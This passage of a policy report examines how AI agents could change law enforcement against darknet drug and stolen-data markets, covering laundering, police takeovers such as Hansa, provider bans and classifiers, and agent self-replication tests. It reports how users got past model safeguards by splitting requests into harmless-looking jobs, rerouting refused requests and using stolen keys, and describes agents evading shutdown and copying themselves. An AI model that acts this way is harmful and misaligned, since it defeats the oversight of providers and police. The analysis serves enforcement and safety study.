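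The next step is to find out who owns a group. An investigator can buy something on a market and see which address receives the payment. If money from that address's group later reaches a currency exchange that checks its customers' identities, the police can ask the exchange for a name. ElBahrawy and colleagues used such groups to find more than 8 million users who had dealt directly with 31 markets. They warn that there is no master list to check the grouping against. Analysts leave an address unnamed if it doesn't meet all their conditions, so a payment trail can have gaps.

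Criminals pay laundering services to break these trails. Police closed one of the largest recent examples, AudiA6, in June 2026. Palmer reports in *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform Taken Out by FBI and Europol* (2026) that investigators suspect it laundered more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025. Europol linked it to at least 15 ransomware operations and major cryptocurrency thefts. AudiA6 charged up to 10% and usually returned the money in less than an hour. It used thousands of stolen identities and accounts, and paid people known as money mules to help move the funds.

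Police arrested two alleged administrators of AudiA6 in Georgia, took more than 30 servers and 25 domains, and blocked the group's Telegram accounts. The suspects are also believed to have run a criminal forum, Dark2Web, which closed at the same time. But police froze or seized only about €778,000 in cryptocurrency, or 0.2% of the money AudiA6 allegedly laundered. The servers may be more useful to investigators than the seized money if they contain customer records.

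Replacing a market's staff with agents would change little about tracing its payments or freezing its funds. The ledger records a payment the same way whoever sends it. Agents could move money quickly, but AudiA6 already did so with a process that relied partly on people. Companies that issue digital currencies can still freeze them, as Tether's help with the Xinbi seizures shows. Markets that accept only Monero are harder to trace, whether agents or people run them.

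### Turning cryptocurrency into cash

A market's owner will usually want to spend the profits, which means dealing with someone outside the market. One such person was "ElonmuskWHM", who advertised on White House Market and mailed cash to customers in exchange for cryptocurrency. The FBI identified him as Anurag Pramod Murarka, a man from India. US authorities approved his visa application to draw him into the country and arrested him there in 2023.

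The FBI then ran his business for nearly a year, according to 404 Media's *‘Elon Musk’ Was a Prolific Money Launderer for Hackers and Drug Traffickers*. Customers believed they were still dealing with him. Before and after the takeover, investigators linked the business to drug traffickers in Miami, a knifepoint robbery in San Francisco and several multimillion-dollar hacks. They also used the business to investigate a suspected member of Scattered Spider, a hacking group.

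US agents had used a similar method before. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Parma men among those charged as part of crackdown on Darknet vendors* describes how Homeland Security Investigations agents posed as a money launderer on darknet markets for a year to identify vendors. In both operations, the police could reach customers of many markets without controlling any of them.

An agent could negotiate with a launderer for its owner, but like Murarka's customers, it could not tell whether the launderer was an FBI officer. Cash also has to reach a person somewhere, so this chokepoint would remain as effective as it is now as long as a human took the profits. It would matter much less if the agent kept its income in cryptocurrency and spent it only on servers and other services.

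*Hydra*, a study of the market of that name, suggests that financial regulation can also limit how large a market grows. Running a market is less attractive when the owner can't convert all of its earnings into usable money, even if its staff cost little.

### The people who send the parcels

Even if an AI agent runs the market, people still have to send and collect the drugs. Police can buy from a vendor and examine the parcel, search packages, or use addresses from a seized market.

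Operation TorNado combined several of these methods between May 2025 and October 2026. It targeted users of the closed markets Archetyp, Bohemia, Nemesis, Kingdom and Tor2Door, as well as traders on forums, single-vendor shops and encrypted messaging services. Europol's blockchain analysts traced payments, and the agency coordinated the national cases to avoid duplicate work (Zorz, 2026, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*).

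Of the 354 arrests, 132 were in the United States, 59 in the United Kingdom and 45 in Hungary. Finland arrested one person but questioned people 159 times. King, citing FBI figures, reports that police also seized 5.7 metric tons of drugs and 209 firearms. The $234 million in seized cash and cryptocurrency averages about $660,000 per arrest, although a few large seizures may account for most of it.

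Some of the cases show how physical evidence leads to a vendor, and that evidence would have existed even if an AI had been the operator. The FBI traced two suspected overdose deaths in Ohio to a vendor in North Carolina. In Florida, prosecutors charged two brothers with selling counterfeit oxycodone pills that laboratory tests found to contain nitazenes, opioids that can be stronger than fentanyl. An Oregon group allegedly sold drugs through Telegram but delivered them through the US Postal Service.

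In 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Seize Record Amounts of Illegal Drugs* announced Operation RapTor, which led to 270 arrests. TorNado was larger, but 354 people are still less than 0.1% of Archetyp's 600,000 users. Police can't arrest that many users, so it matters whom they choose.

Trade is concentrated among a few sellers, which helps enforcement agencies choose whom to target. Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues found that 5% of sellers received 81% of sellers' total revenue. If Archetyp's 3,200 vendors had the same distribution, about 160 of them would have received most of the revenue. Arresting those 160 could disrupt supply for a while, but smaller vendors might expand to replace them because the customers would remain.

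Police can rarely disrupt a stolen-data market through its deliveries, because they have no parcel to inspect and no postal address to visit. Enforcement agencies have to rely more on targeting the market's servers, payments and service providers.

### What closing a market achieves

Buyers and vendors often move to other markets when one closes, which criminologists call displacement. An early example is Operation Onymous, in which police from 17 countries closed Silk Road 2 and many other sites in 2014. ElBahrawy and colleagues cite an analysis of a large police operation that year which found effects on drug supply and demand, but not on prices. Van Wegberg and Verburgh cite Carnegie Mellon University research that found more trade after the closures of both Silk Roads. They also cite the sociologist Isak Ladegaard, who linked the increase to media coverage. Potential customers may learn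 from news of a closure that such markets exist.

Larger studies confirm that users move quickly to other markets after a closure. ElBahrawy and colleagues found that recovery took nine days on average, but a few slow recoveries raised that figure, and the median was three days. Five days after a closure, 85% of the users who would normally have returned were using another market.

The people who moved had also traded more. Their median was about $3,900 exchanged in Bitcoin, ten times the median for those who didn't move. A closure therefore drives away many occasional users but reduces trade relatively little.

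After Archetyp closed in June 2025, vendors reappeared on forums within hours, according to *An archetypal drug market* by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC). They used their PGP keys to prove who they were, and many moved to two existing markets, Abacus and TorZon. GI-TOC judged this recovery faster and larger than earlier ones. Europol's 2026 assessment of internet crime also lists the rapid replacement of closed markets as a current trend, Zorz reports.

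Vendors of stolen data seem just as mobile. *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets* maps how they moved between sites and finds that the pattern stayed stable after a police operation. Past movements predicted where vendors went next. Police might use such a map to prepare for a closure by watching or infiltrating the likely destination, as they did with Hansa.

### Did Hansa damage trust?

The Hansa operation may have had a different effect, because it exposed users' private information as well as closing a place to trade. In Bradley and Stringhini's data, over 60% of early comments about the consequences of AlphaBay's disappearance mentioned lost money. After the FBI's role became public, that share fell to 13%, and many more people worried about what the police now knew. Some said that losing data was worse than losing cryptocurrency.

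Van Wegberg and Verburgh looked for changes in what vendors did. They identified 220 vendors who joined Dream Market, the new market leader, in July and August 2017, and searched for their earlier accounts. The chart in their paper gives these origins:

| Where Dream Market's new vendors had traded | Share |
|---|---|
| AlphaBay only | 50% |
| No earlier account found | 40% |
| Both AlphaBay and Hansa | 8% |
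| Hansa only | 2% |

The number of vendors with no earlier account grew after Hansa closed, while the number arriving from Hansa stopped growing. The researchers infer that many Hansa vendors abandoned their old names and keys and started again without a reputation. Among the vendors with a known past, about a third had changed their username, their PGP key or both.

This is suggestive, but other explanations are possible. Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer of its vendors would have arrived in any case. Some of the 40% were probably new to the trade, and the paper gives no comparable figure for an ordinary month. The data also end about six weeks after Hansa's closure.

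Even if all of those roughly 88 vendors had been experienced sellers hiding their old identities, their direct losses would have been modest. Evolution's vendors lost an average of $4,800 each, along with their ratings. At that rate, the total would be about $420,000, while AlphaBay alone had handled an estimated $1 billion since 2014. Vendors who also gave up their old keys may have lost more, because they couldn't ask former customers to follow them.

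The longest-lasting measured change is a 97% fall in the number of vendors who traded on several markets at once. These vendors had the highest net incomes, so the operation seems to have affected an important group. But other parts of the trade recovered. Direct payments between sellers, which may reflect wholesale supply, shrank after the operation and grew again in 2019 and 2020.

Users were frightened but mostly carried on. Some suspected that Dream Market was another police trap, since Hansa had also been the obvious place to go. Dream Market still grew from about 10,000 users to almost 20,000 in the first nine months of 2017. About 85% of comments that stated a clear intention came from people who planned to keep trading, though some would now buy only small amounts from vendors they trusted.

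Ordinary closures probably interrupt trade briefly, while secret takeovers by police probably also make some experienced vendors give up valuable reputations or trade more cautiously. Neither has reduced trade for long. The more certain benefit of a takeover is the information it gives police about people they might arrest.

### Would cheap rebuilding speed recovery?

After a market closes, users usually move to an existing one rather than wait for a new one. On average, 66% of those who moved in the first week after a closure went to the same existing market, typically the one with the most trade. Agents' ability to build a market in days would have made little difference to these users, so it wouldn't necessarily make closures pointless.

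Agents could also gain little by speeding up recovery, because it is already fast. Darknet markets sold about $2.5 billion in 2025, or $6.8 million a day. If a closure removed half of that trade, which then returned at a steady rate over nine days, the markets would lose about $15 million in sales, or 0.6% of the year's total. Agents that made recovery instantaneous could save no more than that per closure.

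When a market closes, agents could help the surviving markets absorb its users by checking vendors' signatures, importing their old reviews and answering questions. The surviving markets might then lose fewer customers. In July 2017, Dream Market's registrations rose from about 20 a day to more than 60, and on some days reached 180, while Hansa had to suspend registrations.

Rebuilding would matter more if police closed all the large markets within a few days. Users would have no obvious place to go, and an operator who quickly opened a working site might attract many of them. But police and thieves could use agents to build convincing sites just as quickly, so users might become more suspicious of all new markets.

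This could make trust a better chokepoint than it is now. Police might only need to run a market occasionally, and announce it afterwards, to keep users suspicious of every new one. But experience with Dream Market suggests many users would accept the risk if they wanted the drugs enough.

### AI tools for investigators

AI may help the police most by sorting through large volumes of evidence. After Hansa closed, some Reddit users argued that officers would have too much data to investigate anyone. The earlier Operation Hyperion gave them some reason to think so. In late 2016, police contacted thousands of suspected users by letter, by phone and in person, and many of those who described the experience on Reddit said the police knew about purchases from before 2014, more than two years earlier.

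A language model could translate seized messages, pick out threats or postal addresses, and group orders that seem to involve the same supplier. Officers would need to check the results, but they could start with the most promising cases. If this cut the delay from years to weeks, more suspects would still be trading when the police arrived, and more of the evidence would still exist.

Investigators also want to know which accounts on different sites belong to the same person. Without AI, Van Wegberg and Verburgh used a search engine for darknet markets to match usernames and PGP keys, and connected 131 of 220 new vendors to earlier accounts. Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues instead used payments to identify sellers. Their program labels a user as a seller if the user meets several conditions, such as receiving at least three times as much money as they send. Its estimates of the number of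 sellers were reasonable for the nine markets with official figures.

A language model might find links that these methods miss by comparing how people write, what they sell, and how they describe it. Public accounts of TorNado credit blockchain analysis and cooperation between countries and don't mention such a tool, so how useful it would be to police is uncertain. The main difficulty is false matches. If an investigator compared one vendor with all 40,000 on a market the size of AlphaBay, a program that wrongly matched only one account in 1,000 would still produce about 40 false suspects along with the right one.

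| Rate of false matches | False suspects among 40,000 accounts | Chance that a match is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 400 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 71% |

The last column assumes that the vendor has exactly one account on the other market and that the program always finds it. Even at the lowest error rate, a match would only be a lead, and police would need independent evidence, such as a payment or a parcel, before searching someone's home.

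Agents may also make writing style less useful as evidence. If an agent writes a market's announcements and support messages, a stylistic match may identify the model that wrote them rather than the site's owner. Vendors who use chatbots to write their listings will also increasingly sound alike. Payments and physical goods are less affected, so they may become more important as evidence.

Police could also use agents for undercover work. Officers who take over a market or a laundering business have to answer customers at all hours in the style of the person they replaced, and an agent could do much of this. But it could create legal problems if it persuaded people to commit crimes they wouldn't otherwise have committed. An agent could repeat this mistake in thousands of conversations before a supervisor noticed, far more than a single officer could.

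### The cost of letting a market run

Hansa's vendors kept selling drugs while the Dutch police ran the market, which van Wegberg and Verburgh report lasted 27 days. At the March 2017 rate, sales over that period would have been about $3.4 million, and they were probably higher because AlphaBay's users were arriving. Many of the Reddit users who discussed the operation's legitimacy called it hypocritical for letting the sales continue.

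The police banned fentanyl only two days before the closure, perhaps because they feared that an earlier ban would look suspicious. But users treated the ban as an ordinary business decision, and some thought it made Hansa safer from the police. Future investigators might therefore be able to ban the most dangerous goods as soon as they take over a market, without revealing themselves. If the market already used an agent to screen listings, they could make the agent's rules stricter.

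The authorities also accept some harm when they watch without intervening. Incognito stayed open for 20 months after the FBI first searched its servers, and the customer from Arkansas died during that time. Public records don't establish whether the FBI could have closed the site earlier, or whether he would have bought similar pills elsewhere. During the ElonmuskWHM operation, the FBI may have given criminals tens of thousands of dollars to identify them.

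The case for waiting is that closing a market immediately mostly sends people to another one, while a few more weeks of observation can identify large suppliers. This argument is stronger when the police have a specific plan and a closing date. It weakens as the weeks pass, because new customers face the same dangers while each additional address adds less to the investigation.

Courts may also disagree about what police are allowed to do. In *Examining the effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market* (2017), van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues expected the legality of the Hansa takeover to come before the courts, even though the police had obtained authorization. Running Hansa took up officers' time every day, which gave the police a reason to end the operation. If an agent ran the market, leaving it open would take much less of their time and they would be more tempted to continue, so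 a judge might need to set a time limit in advance.

### How agents change each chokepoint

These judgments assume that agents do the staff's work and that a human owner still takes the profits.

| Chokepoint | Main case | Effect of using agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Hansa's four moderators | Much weaker | Police have few or no employees to identify or recruit |
| Operator | Bohemia's two administrators | Weaker | The site may outlast the arrest, but the owner can surrender control |
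| Servers | DarkMarket | About the same | A site may return faster, but its server may contain more evidence |
| Payments | AudiA6 | About the same | Payment records don't depend on who sends the money |
| Cash-out | ElonmuskWHM | About the same | The owner still needs spendable money |
| Vendors and parcels | Operation TorNado | About the same for drugs | People still have to handle the goods |
| Users' trust | Hansa | Possibly stronger | Police can take over or imitate a market more easily |

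## What can model providers and hosting companies do?

Replacing a market's moderators with agents deprives the police of informants, but it makes the market depend on a language model. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can refuse to help, read what the agent reads and close the account. An operator who runs an open-weight model avoids these controls but still needs a computer to run it on, and often rents one, so hosting companies are a second point at which the market can be stopped.

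### From refusals to shared intelligence

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this first control works best when users state their purpose. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes two Iranian security units that used Claude. Claude refused their explicit requests for propaganda and for profiles of people, but it helped build many of the surveillance tools they wanted. Someone building a drug market could benefit from the same weakness, because code for escrow, ratings and customer messages looks much the same whatever the site sells.

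Providers also use classifiers, separate programs that check each exchange and can block it immediately. Anthropic uses them on its most capable models to stop work on ransomware and large-scale data theft, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). Security professionals whose defensive work resembles an attack can apply to a verification program. A classifier for drug sales could catch a buyer's complaint about weak heroin, but not a message that mentions only a late parcel.

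Monitoring an account over time can reveal misuse that isn't apparent from a single exchange. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents. These requests seemed mundane, but the same user also had Claude write briefings on how the purchases would get around European trade controls. Anthropic banned the account. This monitoring requires records, which a provider doesn't always have. One reseller served virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and hid their requests by routing them through a service that kept no data.

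A provider can also demand proof of identity. Anthropic can do this when an account shows signs of abuse, such as reselling access, and bans users who fail to comply. The owner of an illicit marketplace might fear this check more than a ban, because the police could later ask the provider for the owner's name.

When a provider bans a user, it usually tries to close every account it can link to the same person or organization, and it may share what it has learned. Anthropic discovered a Kenyan propaganda operation through a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. After a data-theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organizations in 2025, Anthropic shared technical details with partners and began building a classifier for that type of activity.

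| Control | What it could reveal about a market | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | An open request to build or run a drug market | Code for a shop that could sell anything |
| Classifier | A message that names a drug | A complaint about a late parcel |
| Account monitoring | A pattern across many disputes | Work in accounts that the provider can't link |
| Identity check | The name of a paying customer | A stolen identity |
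| Shared intelligence | The same user on another company's service | A model on a private computer |

### A hundred ordinary complaints

Most messages read by an illicit market's agent would resemble those of any online shop. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of a drug market's messages and, by mistake, 0.1% of an honest shop's. A single flag would be weak evidence of a drug market, because honest shops vastly outnumber drug markets. But the provider could run the classifier on 100 messages from each account and investigate only the accounts with at least three flags.

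| Account | Average flags per 100 messages | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| Drug market | 5 | 88% |
| Honest shop | 0.1 | 0.015% |

If the provider served 100,000 honest shops, it would investigate about 15 by mistake, which a small team could handle. The calculation assumes that flags are independent, but in practice they wouldn't be. An honest pharmacy might trigger dozens of flags, and an illicit market might trigger none if its users mentioned only order numbers.

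The more of an illicit market an agent runs, the easier the market is for the model provider to recognize, because the provider can see more of the business. An agent that only settles disputes might handle little besides complaints and tracking numbers. One that managed the whole market would also read vendors' applications, decide whether to allow opiates, and pay for the servers.

A provider that recognized a market would face a choice like the one Dutch police faced with Hansa. Closing the account immediately would stop its model from helping to sell drugs, but would also warn the owner before police could get a warrant.

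### What survives a ban

A ban does more damage if the market needs the provider's model every day. If the market calls the model for every decision, the provider can stop those decisions at any time, without finding the server or knowing who owns it. If the agent only settled disputes, the damage might be small. At Incognito's average of 514 orders a day, with 2% disputed, a three-day interruption would leave about 31 disputes unsettled, involving roughly $5,000. Losing an agent that managed the whole market would be more serious, because nobody would repair the site or pay its bills until the owner stepped in.

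Software that a model helped write keeps working after the provider bans the user. The clearest example is Lakana 360, the Malian surveillance system described in Anthropic's September report. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. One component uses a language model to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had Claude remove its warrant requirement.

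Anthropic's ban ended Claude's work on the design but did not stop the surveillance, because the system was already running on local computers with a local model. A group in Yemen that used Claude to develop rocket guidance software had also built an offline simulation toolkit by the time Anthropic closed the group's accounts.

A ban would still matter to a market owner who couldn't program and had used a leading model to write the site, because the site would eventually need repairs. In the repair trials described earlier, the cheaper GLM-5.3 passed only about half as often as GPT-6 Astra, so switching models could leave many more faults unrepaired. The owner could hire a programmer instead, but the programmer would be one more person who might talk to the police.

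### Do bans last?

Providers publish much more about what banned users did than about what happened to them afterward. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample may not represent all banned users. Each account was scored from 0 to 100 based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

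The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of that increase. The figures also can't show whether bans worked, because the study describes users' activity before the ban and doesn't follow them to new accounts or other companies' models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the most sophisticated users may have avoided Anthropic from the start.

The study is more useful as a guide to what providers should look for. Users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their score. The highest-scoring user, who ran a spying campaign against governments and critical infrastructure, used 30 attack techniques, fewer than some low-risk users. That user stood out by connecting the techniques so that an agent could carry out most of the attack unsupervised. An agent-run market might also be easier to recognize by how its tasks fit together than by any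 unusual request.

Some users hide how their tasks fit together. One Iranian developer of surveillance malware worked through free accounts in 16 organizations. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into small, harmless-looking jobs. The Yemeni group also split its project across sessions and got some requests past the safeguards.

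The platform that served the virologists provides the best evidence on how long a ban lasts. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays that carried its traffic, and informed other AI companies and governments. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through new subscriptions under new identities and had modified it so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

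That operator had paying customers and a strong reason to return, as a market's owner would. But Anthropic's published cases aren't typical, so they may overstate how often banned users come back. An ordinary thief who loses an account may give up, and that case would go unreported.

Safeguards can also be useful when they only push people toward worse models. A researcher planning bird flu experiments did all the work on two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones block such requests. The Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, which its employees thought had weaker safeguards. A market's owner could also switch to a weaker model, but it would probably make more mistakes with other people's money.

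OpenAI has published similar cases. In August 2026 it banned accounts that belonged to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The criminals had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls. Blocking registrations goes further than closing accounts, because the most obvious next step for banned users is to open new ones.

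In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two propaganda operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operation ran a fake research center in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the center published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know who they were working for. Those employees could continue their work without ChatGPT, and a marketplace that kept a few human moderators would have the same protection against a provider's ban.

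### Stolen keys and resold access

A person who can't open an account can use someone else's. Companies that build products on a model connect to it with an API key, a secret code that identifies the account and determines who pays. Thieves look for keys that companies have accidentally left in public code or apps. Anthropic reports that a lone hacker who targeted European political parties worked for a month using only stolen keys. Criminals used another stolen key for about three weeks, and the owner of the French card shop was among those who benefited.

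Stolen keys undermine identity checks because the account belongs to a real customer, who may have passed every check. But the customer can notice an unexpected bill and cancel the key, so an agent that depended on stolen keys would risk losing access to its model without warning.

Resellers offer a steadier supply by using many accounts and replacing those the provider closes, but they are dangerous to their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model and installed software that stole customers' login details. Other resellers save conversations and sell them to AI companies as training data. A market that used such a service would give strangers its users' complaints and, if an agent managed the business, perhaps control of its wallet.

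A market that used a Chinese model to avoid American companies might still have ended up in an American company's records. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic's Claude in ten days, and DeepSeek did something similar. Anthropic could therefore see material from people who thought they were using Chinese models, including surveillance footage uploaded by someone it believes was connected to the Chinese military.

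### How far behind are open-weight models?

Criminals who run an open-weight model themselves don't need an account with a model provider. The developer can't withdraw the model, and users can alter it to refuse less often. Underground sites already sell models with their restrictions removed, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

Hackers are using AI from sources that account bans largely can't reach. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It attributed their low cost largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC also found that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and were easy to detect because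 the tools were so noisy. Its findings concern break-ins rather than markets, but an owner could presumably get a model from the same sources.

Estimates of how far open models trail frontier models vary with the task. The Chinese model Kimi 2.5 came out in late January 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.2. An independent evaluation described by Lawfare found it competitive with both on structured cybersecurity tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting new flaws. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute warned in June that open models could soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and a specialized version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

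METR's measurements give a rough idea of what such a delay is worth. Its longest time horizon for a public model is 27 hours, and horizons double about every 3.6 months. If open models follow the same path with a delay, their horizons would be:

| Delay | Open model's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 18 hours |
| 6 months | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 2.7 hours |

A year's delay would make a large difference to someone building a market today. But it would only postpone the problem, because open models would reach 27 hours in late 2027.

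Some of the work of running a market can already be done without a leading model. In the study of shopping disputes described earlier, a small, cheap model acting as a jury agreed with people more often than the best large model did on its own. Provider controls are therefore likely to be most effective while someone is building a market and less effective once it is running.

### Identity checks for servers

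An open-weight model still needs a computer, so governments could require companies that rent out computers to identify their customers. But a market wouldn't need much computing power. At 620,000 tokens per dispute, as in that study, ten disputes a day would average about 72 tokens a second, which a good desktop computer could probably manage with a small model. A hundred disputes a day would average about 720 tokens a second, which one rented server with AI chips could probably manage. Rules that apply only to very large purchases of computing power wouldn't cover either.

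Some proposals cover smaller customers. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers, including those who buy through foreign resellers. The companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The reporting duty wouldn't affect a market that used an existing model, but the identity check could apply to whoever rented its server. The department had not finalized the rule more than a year later.

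The European Union's NIS2 directive already requires companies that sell domain names to collect and verify customers' names and contact details. Operators of Tor sites don't need to buy a domain, because the Tor software generates the address. But people who run illicit sites often buy ordinary domains as well, and the one Lin bought helped the FBI identify him.

Some criminals use mainstream companies, where better customer checks might catch them. The owner of the French card shop rented servers from Amazon, and the dating fraud kept part of its system on Google Cloud. Payment companies can also help, since a bank card usually leads to a person whose identity a bank has checked. This doesn't help if the customer pays in cryptocurrency or uses a stolen card.

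Criminals can also defeat the identity checks. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that tricked people into completing genuine identity checks and then took over the verified sessions. Others use stolen identities, as the laundering service AudiA6 did. Stricter checks make stolen identities more valuable, so some of the harm falls on the people whose documents criminals steal.

Identity checks can also turn away lawful customers. Suppose a host has a million customers, of whom 100 run illicit sites. If a check rejected 1% of the lawful ones, because they lacked the right documents or the software made a mistake, the host would lose about 10,000 lawful customers. Even if the check caught all 100 criminals, the host would lose about 100 lawful customers for each criminal caught.

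Some people also have good reasons to hide their names from a host. Anthropic's September report describes Chinese and Iranian security agencies that used AI to track dissidents abroad. An exiled journalist who had to upload a passport to publish a website would have to trust the host never to leak it or hand it over. Hosts could limit this harm by asking for identification only when an account shows signs of abuse, as Anthropic does. But a server that holds a Tor site might show few such signs, because encryption hides what visitors do there.

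### Hosts that ignore the rules

Illicit markets can avoid these rules by renting from companies that don't follow them. "Bulletproof" hosts advertise that they ignore complaints and police requests. Incognito's host openly sought darknet markets as customers, so an identity rule for Amazon would not have affected Incognito.

Such hosts still depend on ordinary companies for internet connections, and governments can pressure those companies. In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian host whose customers included the drug market BlackSprut. Sanctions prohibit Americans from doing business with a company and make foreign firms wary of it. Aeza began moving its operations to a British front company, which the Treasury sanctioned that November. A host loses time and customers when it moves, but Aeza's attempt suggests that governments have to keep sanctioning the companies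 a host moves to, just as providers have to keep banning the new accounts that banned users open.

Bulletproof hosts also gather many criminals in one place. In 2019 German police raided CyberBunker, a data center that had hosted Wall Street Market. A court later convicted eight people of forming a criminal organization but acquitted them of aiding their customers' individual crimes. The investigation led police to DarkMarket. A market that avoids identity checks by moving to such a host may therefore be exposed when police investigate another of the host's customers.

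## What if no person is behind the market?

Most ways of stopping an illicit market are easier when it has an owner, because police can arrest the owner and providers can close the owner's accounts. At the fourth degree of automation, an agent would run the market and pay for its own computers, with no person in control. Nobody has publicly documented such a market. But researchers have tested many of the abilities it would need, programmers have tried to build a marketplace without an operator, and courts have had to decide how to treat software that no one controls.

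### What the agent would need

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that earn enough to keep themselves running without human help. It treats independence as a matter of degree. Most of today's agents run on a sponsor's money and stop when the sponsor turns them off. An agent that pays its own bills is more independent, but its host can still shut it down. To survive a shutdown, it has to set up copies of itself elsewhere, and to last, it also has to change its methods as companies and police respond.

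A market agent would therefore need a model, hardware, money and a way to replace lost servers. The model would have to be open-weight, or its developer could cut it off. The hardware could be modest. The smaller models in the newest replication tests run on one data-center chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. Qu and colleagues' condition for self-funding is simple:

*Expected income ≥ cost of the model, tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts*

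Incognito's commission averaged about $8 an order, so three to six orders a day would pay for the chip. A stronger model that needs two newer chips would cost $120 to $192 a day, or the commission on 15 to 24 orders. Even a tiny drug market could cover these chip costs, though it would have other bills, and a small model would probably repair the site badly.

An agent can easily hold money, because a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't require a name. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes payment standards that lawful companies have built so that websites can charge agents directly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet only removes the need for a human to approve each payment. Whoever runs the servers can still turn them off, so the paper rejects some developers' claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous.

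Earning money is harder. Qu and colleagues cite a test in which agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard, and the more recent business trials also ended in losses. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, may be the closest example of self-funding agents. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), its agents have their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue digital tokens to pay for their computing, and create successors. Some survived and others died out. Qu and colleagues consider most such projects fragile because they depend on one source of income, usually a joke currency.

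### Copying an agent is easier than copying a market

A self-copying agent can persist if it creates copies faster than others shut them down, but it can still die out early by chance. Suppose copying and shutdown happen at random, and at any moment each copy is twice as likely to make a new copy as to be shut down. A line that starts with one copy has a 50% chance of dying out. If it starts with five, the chance is about 3%.

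A market doesn't benefit as much from copies of its agent. Buyers need one site to visit, and that site needs one consistent record of who has paid for what. Ten copies could not each run the market separately without losing track of orders. They could act as backups, but each would need the market's records and the keys to its wallet, so police would have ten places to look for them instead of one.

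### What the replication tests found

METR set out the "rogue replication" threat in 2024. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, which breaks this threat into skills that researchers can test separately. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of storage, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping it running there. For example, an agent might have to buy time on a cloud server or pass an identity check.

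Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that on 11 of the tasks, the best model of early 2023 scored less than 5%, while two models scored over 60% by summer 2025. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at setting up copies and keeping access to them. The institute warns that the tasks are simplified and that models would probably fail under real conditions.

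RepliBench scores each skill separately, so a good score doesn't show that a model can perform all the steps in sequence. Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested a whole sequence by telling an agent to break into a second computer, copy an AI model onto it and get the copy working. Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, copied itself. The Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so they copied Qwen.

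| Model | Released | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The percentages exclude attempts that the model refused, which made up more than half of GPT-5.4's attempts. The best Qwen model, small enough to run on a single rented chip, matched GPT-5.4 at 33%. In one demonstration, with no human help after the first instruction, it spread from Canada to computers in the United States, Finland and India in two hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

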